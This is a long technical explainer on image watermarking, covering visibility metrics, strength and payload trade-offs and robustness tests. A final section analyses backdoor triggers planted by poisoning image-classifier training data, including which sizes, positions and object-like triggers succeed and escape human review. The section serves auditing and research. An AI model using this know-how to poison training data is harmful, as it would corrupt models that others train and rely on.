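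Google's tests with outside raters give some support for this caution. Six of the watermarks in Meta's table were also in Google's test. WAM has the lowest PSNR of the six, while Video Seal 0.0 and TrustMark-P have the highest, yet raters reported fewer extra artefacts for WAM than for either. Across all six, watermarks with a higher PSNR tended to do slightly worse with raters (the rank correlation between Meta's PSNR figures and the raters' order is about −0.3). Six watermarks are too few to show that PSNR is misleading in general, and the two companies used different pictures, but these results give no reason to think that people are less likely to notice a watermark with a higher PSNR.

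Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between metrics and human detection. They ranked their 23 attack versions by each of 24 metrics and by how often participants noticed them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If PSNR and SSIM predicted detection well, their correlations would be near −1, because higher scores should mean fewer detections. For LPIPS, the correlation would be near +1.

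| Measure | All attacks, beside the original | All attacks, alone with clean examples | All attacks, alone without examples | Noise only, alone with clean examples | Noise only, alone without examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Share of pixels changed | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

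Eleven of the 24 metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.7 when participants could see the original, and none did when they couldn't. This is probably because the metrics measure the difference between two pictures, which is what participants with the original were judging. Those without it were judging whether a single picture looked wrong.

The individual correlations are rough because there are only 23 attacks, and the 95% confidence interval around −0.48 runs from about −0.1 to −0.75. But most of the metrics show the same decline, and among the noise attacks alone, the correlations are strong again even without the original.

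The bottom row shows how comparing attacks of different shapes can mislead. Noise attacks that changed more pixels were detected more often. Across all attacks, the relation was weak and reversed, because patches change very few pixels but almost everyone sees them.

Four of the attacks show where the metrics fail:

| Addition | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Noticed beside the original | Called suspicious alone, with clean examples |
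| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner noise | 44.3 dB | 0.996 | 0.0002 | 23.3% | – |
| WaNet warp | 33.6 dB | 0.983 | 0.003 | 28.5% | 17.8% |
| Large square patch | 19.0 dB | 0.874 | 0.072 | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| "Nashville" filter | 12.6 dB | 0.722 | 0.083 | 98.6% | 33–39% |

The filter scores worse than the square on all three metrics, but participants found it far less suspicious when they saw it alone. No measure of distance from the original could predict this, because suspicion depends on whether the result looks like an ordinary photograph.

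The warp's PSNR is almost 11 dB lower than that of the Carlini-Wagner noise, although participants noticed the two about equally often when the images were shown beside the original. Moving a sharp edge by a fraction of a pixel changes the pixel values along it a lot, but hardly anyone minds if a branch is slightly further left.

### Metrics that need no original

Some metrics score a picture without comparing it to an original. CLIP-IQA, for example, uses a model trained on pictures and their captions to estimate whether a picture is closer to a description of a good photo or a bad one.

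*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP-IQA with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS on watermarks added to finished images. The four metrics broadly agreed, with some exceptions. One version of the HiDDeN watermark had moderate PSNR and SSIM but the lowest CLIP-IQA score, about 0.73. Another watermark, DWT-SVM, had a fairly good SSIM score but one of the worst LPIPS scores.

Abud and colleagues conclude that no single metric fully describes visibility, and that a complete evaluation needs both metrics that use a reference image and metrics that don't. Their benchmark shows that the metrics give conflicting results, but because it had no human viewers, it can't show which metric accurately reflects the visibility of HiDDeN's watermarks.

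The results for edited pictures show more clearly what each type of metric misses. Rotating a picture gave it a poor LPIPS score because it no longer lined up with the original, but its CLIP-IQA score stayed largely the same. A picture that an image generator had completely redrawn got one of the best CLIP-IQA scores, even though its LPIPS score showed that it differed considerably from the original. A metric without a reference can therefore give a good score to a picture whose contents have changed, as long as the new picture looks good.

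Images marked during generation have no original, so designers often have to rely on metrics of this second type. Abud and colleagues compared 5,000 pictures with and without each of six such marks. For five of the marks, the average CLIP-IQA score changed by less than 1% of its range, and for the sixth, Stable Signature, it fell by 4.2%. These averages suggest that the marks do little harm to overall quality, but they are a poor test for rare failures, because a mark that ruined one picture in two hundred would barely change them.

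Abud and colleagues also calculated FID, which measures how closely one collection of pictures resembles another, in this case real photographs. It improved slightly for five of the six marks, probably because watermarking has small side effects on the generator. FID is even further than CLIP-IQA from measuring whether a person would notice the watermark.

### Which score to trust

The choice depends mainly on the shape of the addition and on whether the viewer will have the original.

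| What someone has added | Most useful score | What still needs viewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faint, even noise | PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS | The exact limit, especially in flat areas |
| One watermark at several strengths | Any of the five metrics that use the original | Whether even the faintest version is invisible |
| Watermarks of different designs | CVVDP and FLIP together, with a separate check of the worst areas | Any ranking in which the scores are close or disagree |
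| A patch | None that averages over the whole picture | Whether the patch looks as if it belongs there |
| A filter or tint | CVVDP, if viewers will have the original | Whether people find the colours suspicious |
| A warp | None of these | Almost everything |
| A mark made during generation | CLIP-IQA, to catch a general loss of quality | Whether the mark leaves visible flaws |

The advice on noise and on varying the strength has the best support. The main evidence for CVVDP is its agreement with Meta's model, and nobody has published a comparison of CVVDP or FLIP with viewers' answers about a broad set of watermarks. It is sensible to assume that people will see patches unless a test shows otherwise.

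A fixed PSNR limit such as "above 42 dB is invisible" does not work for every kind of addition. Noise of 2 levels has a PSNR of 42.1 dB, and most people missed it in bird photographs shown on their own. TrustMark-Q has a slightly better PSNR of 43.3 dB, but Meta's model predicts that well over 75% of observers would notice it beside the original. The viewing conditions also differ, which is another reason not to use the same limit for both.

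Claims that a mark is invisible, rather than just fainter than another mark, need to be tested with human viewers. So do claims about people who see only the marked picture and not the original, unless the mark is evenly spread noise, and claims about logos, flat art or other pictures unlike the photographs used to train the learned metrics. A designer with fifty candidate versions of one watermark can reasonably use metrics to discard the forty worst and test the remaining ten with people. Including two or three of the discarded versions in that test would let the designer check whether the metrics led them to discard a watermark that nobody could see.

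## Setting the strength of a watermark

Designers can make almost any watermark harder to see by shrinking its residual, but the fainter mark survives fewer edits or has to carry a shorter payload. A claim that one mark is less visible than another therefore means little unless both carry payloads of the same length and survive the same edits.

### Why compression removes the faintest marks

JPEG and similar formats save space by discarding what viewers are least likely to miss, mostly faint, fine detail. Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* that a watermark is easiest to hide in this same detail.

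JPEG rounds each of the 64 coefficients in a block to a multiple of a step size. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the step is 11 for one of the broadest ripples and 99 for the finest checkerboard. Suppose an embedder adds 12 units of one of these patterns to a smooth block that contains neither, which changes the pixels by at most 2 or 3 levels. If the pattern is the ripple, JPEG rounds the 12 to 11 and nearly all of the mark survives, but if it is the checkerboard, JPEG rounds the 12 to 0 and the mark is lost.

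In 1997, Ingemar Cox and colleagues drew an influential conclusion from this: a mark should sit in the parts of the picture that matter most to the eye, such as its broad patterns of light and dark, because compression has to keep them (as summarised in Anam, 2025, *Robustness and Imperceptibility Analysis of Hybrid Spatial-Frequency Domain Image Watermarking*). People also notice changes there most easily, so each change has to be small, and the detector has to add up a great many of them.

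### A mark read by correlation

A simple mark for grey pictures shows how this adding up works.

1. The designer draws a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, with equal numbers of both.
2. The embedder multiplies the pattern by a strength, measured in levels, and adds it to the picture.
3. The reader multiplies each pixel of the picture by the pattern's value at that place and averages the results.

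In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, so the average is close to zero. In a marked one, every pixel also contributes the strength, because (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) are both 1. Dividing the average by its typical random variation gives a score:

z = strength × √pixels ÷ image noise

Image noise here means how much pixel values typically differ from their average. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with a noise of 50 and a mark of strength 1, z is 512/50, or 10.2. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area reduces z to 5.1, if the position of the crop is known.

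The reader reports a mark when the score exceeds 3.09, which happens for an unmarked picture one time in a thousand. The cropped picture's scores average 5.1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 98% of them exceed this threshold. At strength 0.5 they average 2.6, so the reader finds the mark only about 30% of the time.

To carry 16 bits instead, the embedder can randomly divide the pixels into 16 groups and flip the pattern in each group whose bit is 0. The reader gets each bit from the sign of its group's average. Each group has a sixteenth of the pixels, so each bit's score is a quarter of the score for the whole image.

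| Mark and picture | Average score, no payload | Mark found | Each of 16 bits right | All 16 bits right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength 1, whole picture | 10.2 | almost always | 99.5% | 92% |
| Strength 1, quarter of the picture | 5.1 | 98% | 90% | 18% |
| Strength 0.5, whole picture | 5.1 | 98% | 90% | 18% |
| Strength 0.5, quarter of the picture | 2.6 | 30% | 74% | under 1% |

Halving the strength costs as much as losing three quarters of the picture. Quadrupling the payload has the same effect on each bit.

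Avoiding false alarms requires less added distortion. At a threshold of 3.09, a service that checks a million unmarked pictures a day would raise about a thousand false alarms daily. A threshold of 6.0 cuts the rate a millionfold, to one in a billion, but the watermark reader would then find the cropped mark of strength 1 only 19% of the time. Raising the strength to 1.57 restores detection to 98% and lowers PSNR by about 4 decibels.

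The example rests on several assumptions:

- The reader knows the pattern and exactly where the crop lies. If it is off by one pixel, the score drops to about zero.
- The pattern has nothing in common with the picture.
- Nobody has compressed or altered the remaining pixels.
- Rounding doesn't matter. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a strength of 0.5 really means changing half the pixels by 1 level.
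- The reader treats the whole picture as noise. A better reader would predict each pixel from its neighbours and subtract the prediction, which could reduce the noise several times over.

Because of the last point, a real system can do much better than these figures. The proportions are more useful than the figures themselves.

### Learned marks and the problem of alignment

Gesny and Giboulot (2026) report in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* that neural watermarks behave rather similarly. They marked 10,000 photographs with random messages and examined the numbers that three watermark readers compute just before deciding each bit. These numbers roughly followed a bell curve around the right answers, so each bit has a score like the one above.

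Pixel Seal's average score per bit was 3.07 in unedited pictures, 2.21 after JPEG compression at quality 50 and 1.73 after a crop. These scores correspond to about 99.9%, 98.6% and 95.8% of bits read correctly. TrustMark scored slightly higher in unedited pictures, at 3.11, and higher after compression, at 2.67. But the crop reduced its score to 0.26, which corresponds to about 60% of bits read correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

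The crop probably did so much damage because it put the picture out of alignment with the watermark reader. Bistroń and Piotrowski measured how much worse misalignment is than weakening the watermark. Their test system writes each bit into its own square block of a 256-by-256-pixel picture, and they trained it without any simulated edits. Halving the brightness and cropping to half the area changed the pictures by almost the same amount (a PSNR of 12.2 dB in both cases). The reader got 0.01% of the bits wrong after the brightness change and 49% wrong after the crop.

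Larger blocks tolerate more movement. When Bistroń and Piotrowski rotated the pictures by 10 degrees, the share of wrong bits was 22% with blocks 32 pixels wide, 44% with 16-pixel blocks, and 50% with 2-pixel blocks. But a picture has room for only 64 of the largest blocks, compared with 16,384 of the smallest. Coarse patterns are also usually easier to see than pixel-sized grain, so making a watermark more resistant to rotation can both reduce its payload and make it more visible.

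Training the reader on rotated pictures while the embedder stayed fixed reduced the errors at 5 degrees only from 2.1% to 1.8%. The reader can't recover a bit from a place it doesn't process, so the embedder has to learn a pattern that the reader can still decode after the picture has moved.

### How Meta trained Pixel Seal

Designers can train the embedder and the reader together through simulated edits, under a limit on visible change. Many replace the strict limit with a penalty, whose weight sets the watermark's strength. The weight is hard to choose because a blank mark incurs no penalty. When Souček and colleagues trained Pixel Seal with a heavy penalty on squared pixel changes, the reader never got more than 50% of bits correct.

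Their final method has no such penalty. It relies on a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, while the embedder learns to make this harder. Training has three stages:

1. The embedder and reader practise with a strength setting of 1.0 and no discriminator. The mark is plainly visible, and this stage lasts until the reader stops improving.
2. The discriminator joins in, and the strength falls gradually from 1.0 to 0.2.
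3. The strength stays at 0.2 while the engineers fine-tune the networks, for instance on a particular kind of picture.

The order of the training steps matters, since the watermark reader again learned nothing when Souček and colleagues began with a strength of 0.2 or included the discriminator from the start.

The discriminator judges whether a picture looks marked without comparing it with the original, much as in a single-image test, so a change that looks natural can pass. Souček and colleagues acknowledge that the marked picture may therefore drift from the original. They consider this less of a problem for AI-generated pictures than for professional photography, where the mark should be no stronger than camera noise. The low final strength limits the drift, as does the visibility map, which weakens the mark in flat areas.

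The embedder works at 256 by 256 pixels, but the training program applies the visibility map and the simulated edits at the picture's full size. The discriminator also receives the full-size picture, so it can detect flaws that appear only after stretching.

To make the mark fainter or stronger, Souček and colleagues change what the discriminator sees:

boosted picture = original + β × (marked − original)

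A boosting factor β of 2.5 multiplies the strength of the mark in the discriminator's input by 2.5. The discriminator then detects the mark more easily, so the embedder has to make it fainter. A β of 0.5 has the opposite effect.

The table shows the results for 100 photographs. The combined edit halves the brightness, crops the picture to half its area and compresses it as a JPEG at quality 40. The last column is an estimate of how many of the 256 bits remain usable. It applies a formula from information theory, which Gesny and Giboulot recommend over raw accuracy:

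usable bits = 256 × [1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of wrong bits. The result is the longest message that ideal error correction could carry, if errors are independent and equally common in all pictures.

| Version of Pixel Seal | Predicted visibility, in JNDs | Bits right after the combined edit | Usable bits, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.5 | 0.56 | 96% | 194 |
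| β = 1 (the released version) | 0.44 | 94% | 172 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.30 | 86% | 106 |
| Trained only at 256 by 256 pixels | 0.45 | 68% | 24 |
| No discriminator | 0.96 | 97% | 206 |
| No visibility map | 1.34 | 97% | 206 |

Raising β from 1 to 2.5 lowers the predicted visibility by about a third and the usable payload by nearly 40%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the application. An owner who needs only a 64-bit identifier could still fit it in the faintest version, and would gain little from a stronger one.

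### Better settings and better designs

Changing β can make a mark less visible but also less robust. Training at full resolution improved this trade-off, raising accuracy after the combined edit from 68% to 94% while predicted visibility stayed almost the same.

Full-resolution training improved on the older procedure by removing a mismatch between training and use. That procedure trained the watermark reader on small images with the watermark added directly, but in use the watermark was stretched to fit a large image and then shrunk again. Training on images of different proportions further helped the reader handle cropping and rotation.

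The visibility map also seems to improve the trade-off. The version without a map was more visible than the one without a discriminator, but no more robust to the combined edit. Souček and colleagues report a single result for each version, and their visibility figures are predictions, so small differences may mean little, but the jump from 68% to 94% is too large for that to matter much.

Anyone who claims a better design should compare marks at equal visibility or at equal robustness. Equal PSNR is a weaker substitute.

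### Robustness of published watermarks

Souček and colleagues also compared nine watermarks on 1,000 AI-generated pictures. Geometric edits include cropping and rotation. InvisMark's messages are 100 bits long, but six bits never change, so its payload is 94 bits.

| Watermark | Payload in bits | Predicted visibility, in JNDs | Bits right after geometric edits | Bits right after the combined edit |
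| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InvisMark | 94 | 0.26 | 77% | 94% |
| Pixel Seal | 256 | 0.34 | 95% | 91% |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 | 1.07 | 80% | 74% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 0.45 | 83% | 69% |
| WAM | 32 | 0.95 | 77% | 62% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 1.66 | 67% | 54% |
| TrustMark-P | 100 | 0.19 | 65% | 52% |
| MBRS | 256 | 1.59 | 52% | 50% |
| CIN | 30 | 1.93 | 52% | 50% |

A more visible watermark isn't necessarily more robust. CIN and MBRS are among the most visible of the nine, but after the combined edit their decoders do no better than chance. TrustMark-P, the faintest, does barely better. All three could still be decoded well after compression alone, which suggests that differences in robustness depend more on alignment than on strength.

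Accuracy per bit is also a poor guide to whether a reader can still detect the mark, because a longer mark needs a smaller share of its bits to be correct. Suppose the reader compares the bits it finds with a known message, and unmarked pictures give random bits. To keep false alarms at 0.01%, a 32-bit mark must have 27 correct bits (84%), while a 256-bit mark needs 159 (62%). By this rule, Video Seal 1.0's average after the combined edit (69%) would count as a detection, but WAM's (62%) would not.

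A detection threshold that is stricter than necessary can also reduce robustness. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) counts Pixel Seal's mark as present when at least 75% of the 256 bits match. Random bits would match that well in fewer than one in a thousand trillion images. Few applications need a false-alarm rate that low, and an owner who accepted more false alarms could use a fainter mark or detect the mark after heavier edits.

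Gowal and colleagues set each watermark's detection threshold to give 0.1% false alarms and averaged the share of missed marks over many kinds of edit. SynthID-O missed the fewest and also did best with Google's raters, so it seems to have a better trade-off than the seven published methods in that test, rather than just a different setting. But Google chose the edits, and a watermark with a low average miss rate can still fail against one kind of edit.

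Gowal and colleagues use a single threshold for all edits. A tester who chose a new threshold for each edit would get better results than any real service could, because a service doesn't know how a picture has been edited. They also set the threshold using large collections of unmarked pictures, because assuming random bits can be misleading.

The widest comparison is WARP, which Abud and colleagues published in September 2026. They tested 32 watermarks against 34 kinds of edit and attack, using 1,000 pictures from each of two collections. StegaStamp was the most robust of the 26 marks that are added to finished pictures, but it changed the pictures much more than its closest rivals. Google's raters also reported the most artefacts for StegaStamp, so the changes that make it robust do appear to be visible. InvisMark was the faintest of the marks that no rival beat on both faintness and robustness.

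Several older watermarks, such as HiDDeN and DWT-DCT, changed pictures a lot and still survived editing poorly. Many recent ones survived moderate compression, blur and small crops. Rotation by anything other than a right angle defeated many otherwise robust watermarks, and redrawing the picture with an image generator did even more damage.

Longer payloads improved detection in WARP up to a point, but Chunky Seal, with 1,024 bits, was no more robust than Pixel Seal, with 256. This fits the correlation example, in which more bits give the reader more to compare but weaken the signal for each bit. WARP's false-alarm results assume that unmarked pictures produce random bits, so they may be too favourable.

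### How much a picture could hold

Barni, Bartolini and colleagues (1999), in *Capacity of the watermark channel*, estimated how large a payload a picture could carry if the watermark changes each frequency component in proportion to its size. This scaling roughly follows the way texture hides changes.

In the correlation example, the picture acts as noise only because the embedder doesn't take it into account. Max Costa showed in 1983 that, in an idealised case where the signals follow a bell curve, a sender who knows the interference can send as much information as if that interference were absent. An embedder always has the picture, so in principle only later edits need to limit the payload.

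An embedder can store a bit in a block by rounding the block's average brightness to the nearest even number for 0 or the nearest odd number for 1. An average of 117.3 becomes 118 to store a 0 or 117 to store a 1. The detector only checks whether the average is closer to an even or an odd number, so the original brightness doesn't affect the result. An edit that shifts the average by more than half a level can still flip the bit. Using wider steps to prevent this makes the mark stronger.

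Miller, Doërr and Cox, in *Applying Informed Coding and Embedding to Design a Robust, High Capacity Watermark*, used a more elaborate system that represents each message by many different signals and picks one that suits the picture. It hid 1,380 bits in pictures of 240 by 368 pixels, or one bit for every 64 pixels, while SynthID-O hides about one for every 1,900. The older mark survived noise, blurring, contrast changes and compression in tests on 2,000 pictures, but all of these leave the pixels in place. The need to survive cropping and rotation may explain much of SynthID-O's lower payload.

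*We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) argues that current watermarks use only a tiny part of the available capacity. Its simplest case is a plain grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels that nobody will edit, with a PSNR of at least 42 dB. That allows every colour value to change by up to 2 levels, so each value has five possible states (−2, −1, 0, +1 and +2) and can carry log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The picture has 196,608 values, so it can carry 456,509 bits in total.

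A watermark that must survive edits can carry far fewer bits. At 42 dB, Petrov and colleagues calculated deliberately conservative minimums of about 26,000 bits for heavy compression, 15,000 for a 30-degree rotation and 904 for the most severe crop, which is still more than three times Pixel Seal's payload.

These figures don't show that such marks are invisible to people. A PSNR limit is a poor measure of what a viewer would notice, and a plain grey picture has no texture to mask a mark. The calculations also consider one edit at a time, use a simplified version of JPEG, and scale up results from 16-by-16-pixel pictures.

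Petrov and colleagues retrained Video Seal on a single plain grey picture, without edits and with squared error as the only measure of quality. It learned to hide 512 bits but failed at 1,024. A much simpler network, with one layer for embedding and one for reading, hid 2,048 bits at a PSNR of 40 dB. Video Seal's design must therefore limit its payload, at least in this artificial task.

Petrov and colleagues then built Chunky Seal, a version of Video Seal with an embedder about 90 times as large. It carries 1,024 bits instead of 256, with similar PSNR (45.3 dB against 44.4) and similar accuracy after ordinary edits (99.2% against 99.3%). But its LPIPS score, where higher is worse, is more than four times as high (0.0085 against 0.0019). They call this only slightly higher, but they did not test it with viewers, so part of the extra payload may have been gained by making the watermark more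 visible.

Gesny and Giboulot don't think that increasing size is the right solution. They found that many numbers in the last stage of current readers carry no information, and that each useful number can carry at most one bit. They kept Pixel Seal's architecture but removed its final layer and trained the networks to use all the numbers evenly. The new mark carried about 2.5 times as much information as Pixel Seal at the same PSNR of 48 dB. Its LPIPS was 0.0047, compared with 0.0034 for Pixel Seal. They didn't test it with viewers either.

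An owner who doesn't need longer messages could use such a gain to make the mark fainter instead. If the arithmetic of the correlation example carried over, a mark with 2.5 times the capacity could keep the same payload and robustness at about 63% of the strength, which is 4 dB fainter. There is good evidence of unused capacity, but it is still unclear how much of it designers can use to make marks that people don't see.

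### Marks made during generation

All of this assumes that an embedder changes a finished image. An image generator can instead add the mark during generation, and some designers argue that such a mark need not affect quality.

Gaussian Shading is an example. Many generators start from a grid of random numbers drawn from a bell curve and turn it step by step into a picture. Gaussian Shading uses the payload to decide which part of the curve each number comes from. In the simplest version, a 1 means a positive number and a 0 means a negative one. If the owner first scrambles the payload so that it looks random, the grid looks like any other random grid. To read the mark, a program runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting numbers.

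A viewer then has nothing to find in any single picture, because the generator was just as likely to produce that picture without a mark. Such marks can also be very durable. In WARP, two of them, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, survived redrawing by image generators far better than marks added after the picture was generated.

Gowal and colleagues accept that these methods can be lossless in this sense, but object that they may make a generator's pictures less varied. If a company put the same scrambled message into every picture, every grid would have the same arrangement of positive and negative numbers. Each picture might look perfect, but four pictures from one prompt could be more alike than they would be without the mark. To check for this, a tester would have to generate many pictures from each prompt, with and without the mark, and compare how much they vary, which is much harder than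 showing people a marked picture beside its original.

These marks also involve a trade-off between robustness and payload. Cao and colleagues note that the size of the generator's internal grid affects how much a mark can carry. Tree-Ring, one of the best-known methods, carries no payload. METR, a related mark that carries only 10 bits, had limited robustness in WARP. Bistroń and Piotrowski observe that the marks with the best reported resistance to cropping and rotation carry no message.

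A mark tied to one generator also needs its own detector, and detection can be slow if it means running the generator backwards, which matters when people check far more pictures than they make. Google wanted one mark for all its generators, so it chose to mark finished pictures. Abud and colleagues recommend marking during generation wherever possible, because only those marks reliably survived redrawing. A company with a single generator has good reason to follow that advice, but a camera maker can't, because it has no generator.

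### Choosing a setting

For a mark added to finished pictures, the following order avoids most of the mistakes above.

1. **Define the job.** List the edits that the mark must survive, the payload and the acceptable rate of false alarms. A 30-bit number is enough to identify a billion pictures in a database, though error correction will need extra bits.
2. **Set the visibility limit before seeing any results.** It should name the viewers, what they can compare the picture with, and the largest rise in reported flaws that the owner will accept. The test pictures should include logos, flat art and other hard cases.
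3. **Make several strengths of the same design.** About five is enough to show the shape of the trade-off. If the designer changes the strength after training, the reader may do worse than one trained at the new strength.
4. **Measure each required edit separately.** The threshold should come from a large set of unmarked pictures and stay the same throughout. If the owner needs the payload, the test should count whole messages recovered after error correction.
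5. **Find the usable range.** It runs from the faintest version that survives every required edit to the strongest one that stays within the visibility limit. With Pixel Seal, for example, a limit of 0.4 JNDs leaves only the version with β = 2.5. That version has room for a 64-bit message after the combined edit, but not for a 150-bit one. Bistroń and Piotrowski found that the range narrows as payloads grow.
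6. **If no strength works, change the job or the design.** The owner can shorten the payload, drop an edit from the list or have the embedder work at a higher resolution, which Gowal and colleagues say allows fainter marks but takes more computing. They add that leaving some kinds of picture unmarked can improve the trade-off significantly. The absence of a mark then proves less, and the owner may have a legal duty to mark everything.
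7. **Test the chosen version again, with new pictures and new viewers.** The best of five versions will usually look a little better in the test that selected it than it really is.

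## Why durable backdoor triggers tend to be seen

A watermark can be very faint because engineers build a detector specifically to find it. An attacker who poisons a training set has to rely on a model that someone else is training for another task, such as recognising traffic signs or dog breeds. The trigger also has to keep working after people compress, resize or photograph the images. These requirements favour large, strong, regular patterns, which people also notice when they review the images.

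### How a model has to find the trigger

The watermark reader in the correlation example had the pattern and its exact position, so it could add up a change of 1 level over 262,144 pixels. An image classifier has neither, so it must learn the trigger from a small share of its training pictures while also learning their other features.

Suppose an attacker adds a random pattern with a strength of 1 level to 250 pictures, and the value of each pixel typically varies by 50 levels from picture to picture. Averaging all 250 pictures would still leave a random variation of about 3 levels at each pixel, three times the strength of the pattern. A square that changes pixels by 150 levels stands out in a single picture. (Models don't learn by averaging pictures, so this only gives an idea of the difficulty.)

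The attacker usually doesn't control the training. Engineers can train a watermark reader on cropped and compressed images until it works reliably on them, but a poisoner can only supply altered images and hope that the model learns to recognize the trigger even after editing. Some attackers do run the training, for instance when a customer outsources it to them, and they can probably use fainter triggers.

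### Size, position, colour and number of poisoned images

Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained more than 10,000 models with backdoors to find out which traits of a trigger matter most. They mainly used a plain square 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image, in five positions and three colours, and poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. The images came from a set of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and TinyImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 categories. The success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model labels as the attacker intended.

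The trigger's size mattered more than the share of poisoned images. With 1% of the images poisoned, widening a black square from 6% to 8% of the picture's width raised the attack's success rate on one model from 40% to more than 90%. Even the wider square covers only 0.64% of the picture. At that size, poisoning 2% of the images instead of 0.5% made little difference.

No position or colour worked best on every dataset. On the digit images and CIFAR-10, small squares generally worked better in a corner than in the middle, where they overlap the main object. On TinyImageNet, they mostly failed in the corners and worked in the middle. In the corner of a digit image, a white square worked well, but a black one worked badly because the background was already black, which would also hide it from a person.

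Abad and colleagues also tested WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and SSBA, which hides a faint pattern in each image, much as a watermark embedder does. The table gives the highest success rate for each.

| Trigger | 0.5% of images poisoned | 2% of images poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSBA | 50% | 90% |
| WaNet | 12% | 59% |
| Square | – | 99% |

An attacker who wants a fainter trigger may therefore have to poison more pictures, which gives the auditor more chances to find one. A random sample of 200 pictures would contain about one poisoned picture if 0.5% of all the pictures were poisoned, and about four if 2% were.

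These experiments probably make faint triggers look weaker than they are. The researchers retrained only some layers of pretrained models, and they note that backdoors are easier to plant in a model trained from scratch. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports success rates of 96% to 99% for SSBA with 5% of the images poisoned. So a model can learn a faint trigger if enough of its training images contain it, but that doesn't mean the trigger will still work after someone edits the image.

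### Compression, noise and a shift of one pixel

Many invisible triggers rely on fine detail, which compression discards first, according to *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026). Stronger compression sharply lowered the attacks' success rate, and so did removing the fine detail directly. Compressing the training images also made the backdoor harder to plant.

Wang and colleagues found much the same when they applied blur, compression and noise to pictures with triggers. Compression and noise disabled almost all the invisible triggers, and heavy blur disabled some visible ones too. They tested only JPEG qualities from 1 to 30, so their test gives little evidence about the milder compression that most pictures go through. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, reports another case in which the trigger seems to stop working, at a JPEG quality of 20.

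A strong pattern can be fragile too, if the model has only ever seen it in one place. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020), a paper on defences, the researchers put a small butterfly in the bottom left corner of every poisoned picture. The pictures were 32 by 32 pixels. They then moved the butterfly and measured the success rate on 1,000 pictures for each position:

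| Position of the butterfly in use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Same corner as in training | 99.7% |
| One row higher | 47.8% |
| One column to the right | 14.4% |
| Random | 4.1% |

The model had learned to recognize the butterfly only in one position. Cropping or resizing a picture would often move the pattern by more than one pixel, so a fixed patch can be obvious to an auditor and still fail in practice.

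When the butterfly's position varied in the training pictures, the trigger worked 98% of the time at random positions. Triggers of this kind also survived some cropping. When the researchers cropped nine such objects to 64% of their size, success rates ranged from 40% to 96%, and at 36% they ranged from 21% to 73%.

### Objects that look as if they belong

An attacker can avoid the trade-off between strength and stealth by using a trigger that people see but have no reason to suspect. Such a trigger can be a large, high-contrast object. Xiang, Miller and colleagues used a tennis ball next to a chihuahua, a rainbow in the sky behind an aeroplane and sunglasses on a face.

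Wang and colleagues call their version VSSC, after the four adjectives in the paper's title. They used software to add their triggers, a red flower and a harness, to photographs of dogs. They then tested whether people could spot the harness and five older triggers. For each trigger, 40 people who had been told how the attacks work judged which of 10 altered and 10 unaltered pictures were poisoned, giving 800 answers per trigger.

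The table converts their results into detection and false-alarm rates. The last two columns come from a separate test on dog photographs, in which the researchers printed the altered pictures and photographed the prints. The VSSC figures in those columns are for the red flower.

| Trigger | Altered images called poisoned | Unaltered images called poisoned | d′ | Success on the original file | Success after printing and photographing |
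| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 99.0% | 1.3% | 4.6 | 84% | 10% |
| Second image blended in | 98.0% | 1.8% | 4.2 | 97% | 26% |
| BPP (coarser colours) | 86.2% | 29.0% | 1.6 | 91% | 10% |
| SSBA | 66.3% | 34.8% | 0.8 | 99% | 0% |
| WaNet warp | 57.7% | 28.5% | 0.8 | 99.6% | 76% |
| VSSC object | 41.5% | 44.0% | −0.1 | 96% | 98% |

The viewers could not tell the pictures with the edited harness from the unaltered ones. The percentages in the last column are consistent with a sample of only 42 photographs per trigger, but the gap between VSSC and most of the others is far too large to be due to chance.

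WaNet's 76% is less impressive than it looks, because the same model correctly classified only 33% of photographs of unaltered prints. It may have been assigning the attacker's label to many pictures whether or not they contained the trigger.

Visible triggers are not always durable. The stripes and the blended image were easy to see but failed after printing. The success rate of the BadNets square, which was not in the viewing test, fell from 99.6% to 0%. In a different task, where the attacker wanted software to overlook objects in a scene, a patch's success rate fell only from 95% to 80%, while SSBA's fell from 99% to 40%.

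Real objects worked less reliably as triggers than objects edited into the images. The researchers took 100 photographs with each object in the scene. The success rate was between 59% and 68% when 5% of the training images were poisoned, and between 81% and 100% when 30% were.

### Why people see the object but don't suspect it

Unlike the viewers who judged the other triggers, those in the VSSC test had to decide whether a harness was real or edited in, because their unaltered pictures also contained harnesses. They certainly saw the harness, but dogs often wear one, so its presence didn't help them identify the edited pictures. The result shows that the editing was convincing, but a dataset auditor might still notice the attack, because the auditor has two clues that the viewers lacked.

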